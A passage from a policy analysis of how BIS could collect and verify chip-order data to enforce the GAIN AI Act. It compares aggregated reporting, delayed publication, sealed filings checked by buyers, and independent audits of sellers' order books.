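| Independent auditor | The order book, even from the regulator | The ability to compare companies and ask new questions |

Aggregation worked in 2021 because the department was looking for bottlenecks across an industry, but it would work badly for the GAIN AI Act. Suppose a seller fills nine of its ten American orders on time, but the tenth, a university's order for 100 chips, is two months late. The median delay is zero, but the late order is a backlog and should stop the export. BIS would need data on individual orders to find it. Aggregation also hides little when one seller dominates. If Nvidia made 85 of every 100 chips, the industry total would be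 a good estimate of Nvidia's sales, however many small companies BIS included.

The government already withholds crop reports, which can move market prices, until a set release date. Officials who leak crop information early can go to prison for up to ten years, compared with one year under the Trade Secrets Act. BIS could collect chip sales data every quarter and publish it a year later, when most of the prices and delivery dates would be out of date. The data would help researchers study whether exports had made Americans wait for chips, but it would be useless to a startup that has 15 days to claim chips before they go to China.

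Sealed filing gives BIS the most information. BIS could compare the orders a buyer placed with several sellers and find duplicates, as the 2021 questionnaire was meant to do. The main drawback is that nobody outside the agency can check the figures. If a seller reported a late order as delivered on time, the customer would notice only if it could see the report. BIS could solve this by sending each American buyer the entries for its own orders and asking whether they were right. The buyer would learn nothing about other customers, and BIS would no longer have to rely on the seller's word.

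An auditor could check the whole order book at the seller's office and give BIS only the conclusion, for example that the seller has no overdue American orders. This might have suited Samsung in 2021, if its contracts had allowed an auditor to see the information that Samsung could not send to Washington. A small sample would not be enough, because if one of 500 orders is late, an auditor who checks 50 at random has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. An auditor who sees only one company's books also can't tell whether a customer has placed the same order with a competitor.

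The GAIN AI bills mention audits only for trusted United States persons and don't require an audit of a seller's orders. BIS can already demand a company's books and records under the export control act, so it would not have to rely on an auditor's report alone. It could accept the report for routine sales and ask to see the orders when a customer complained.
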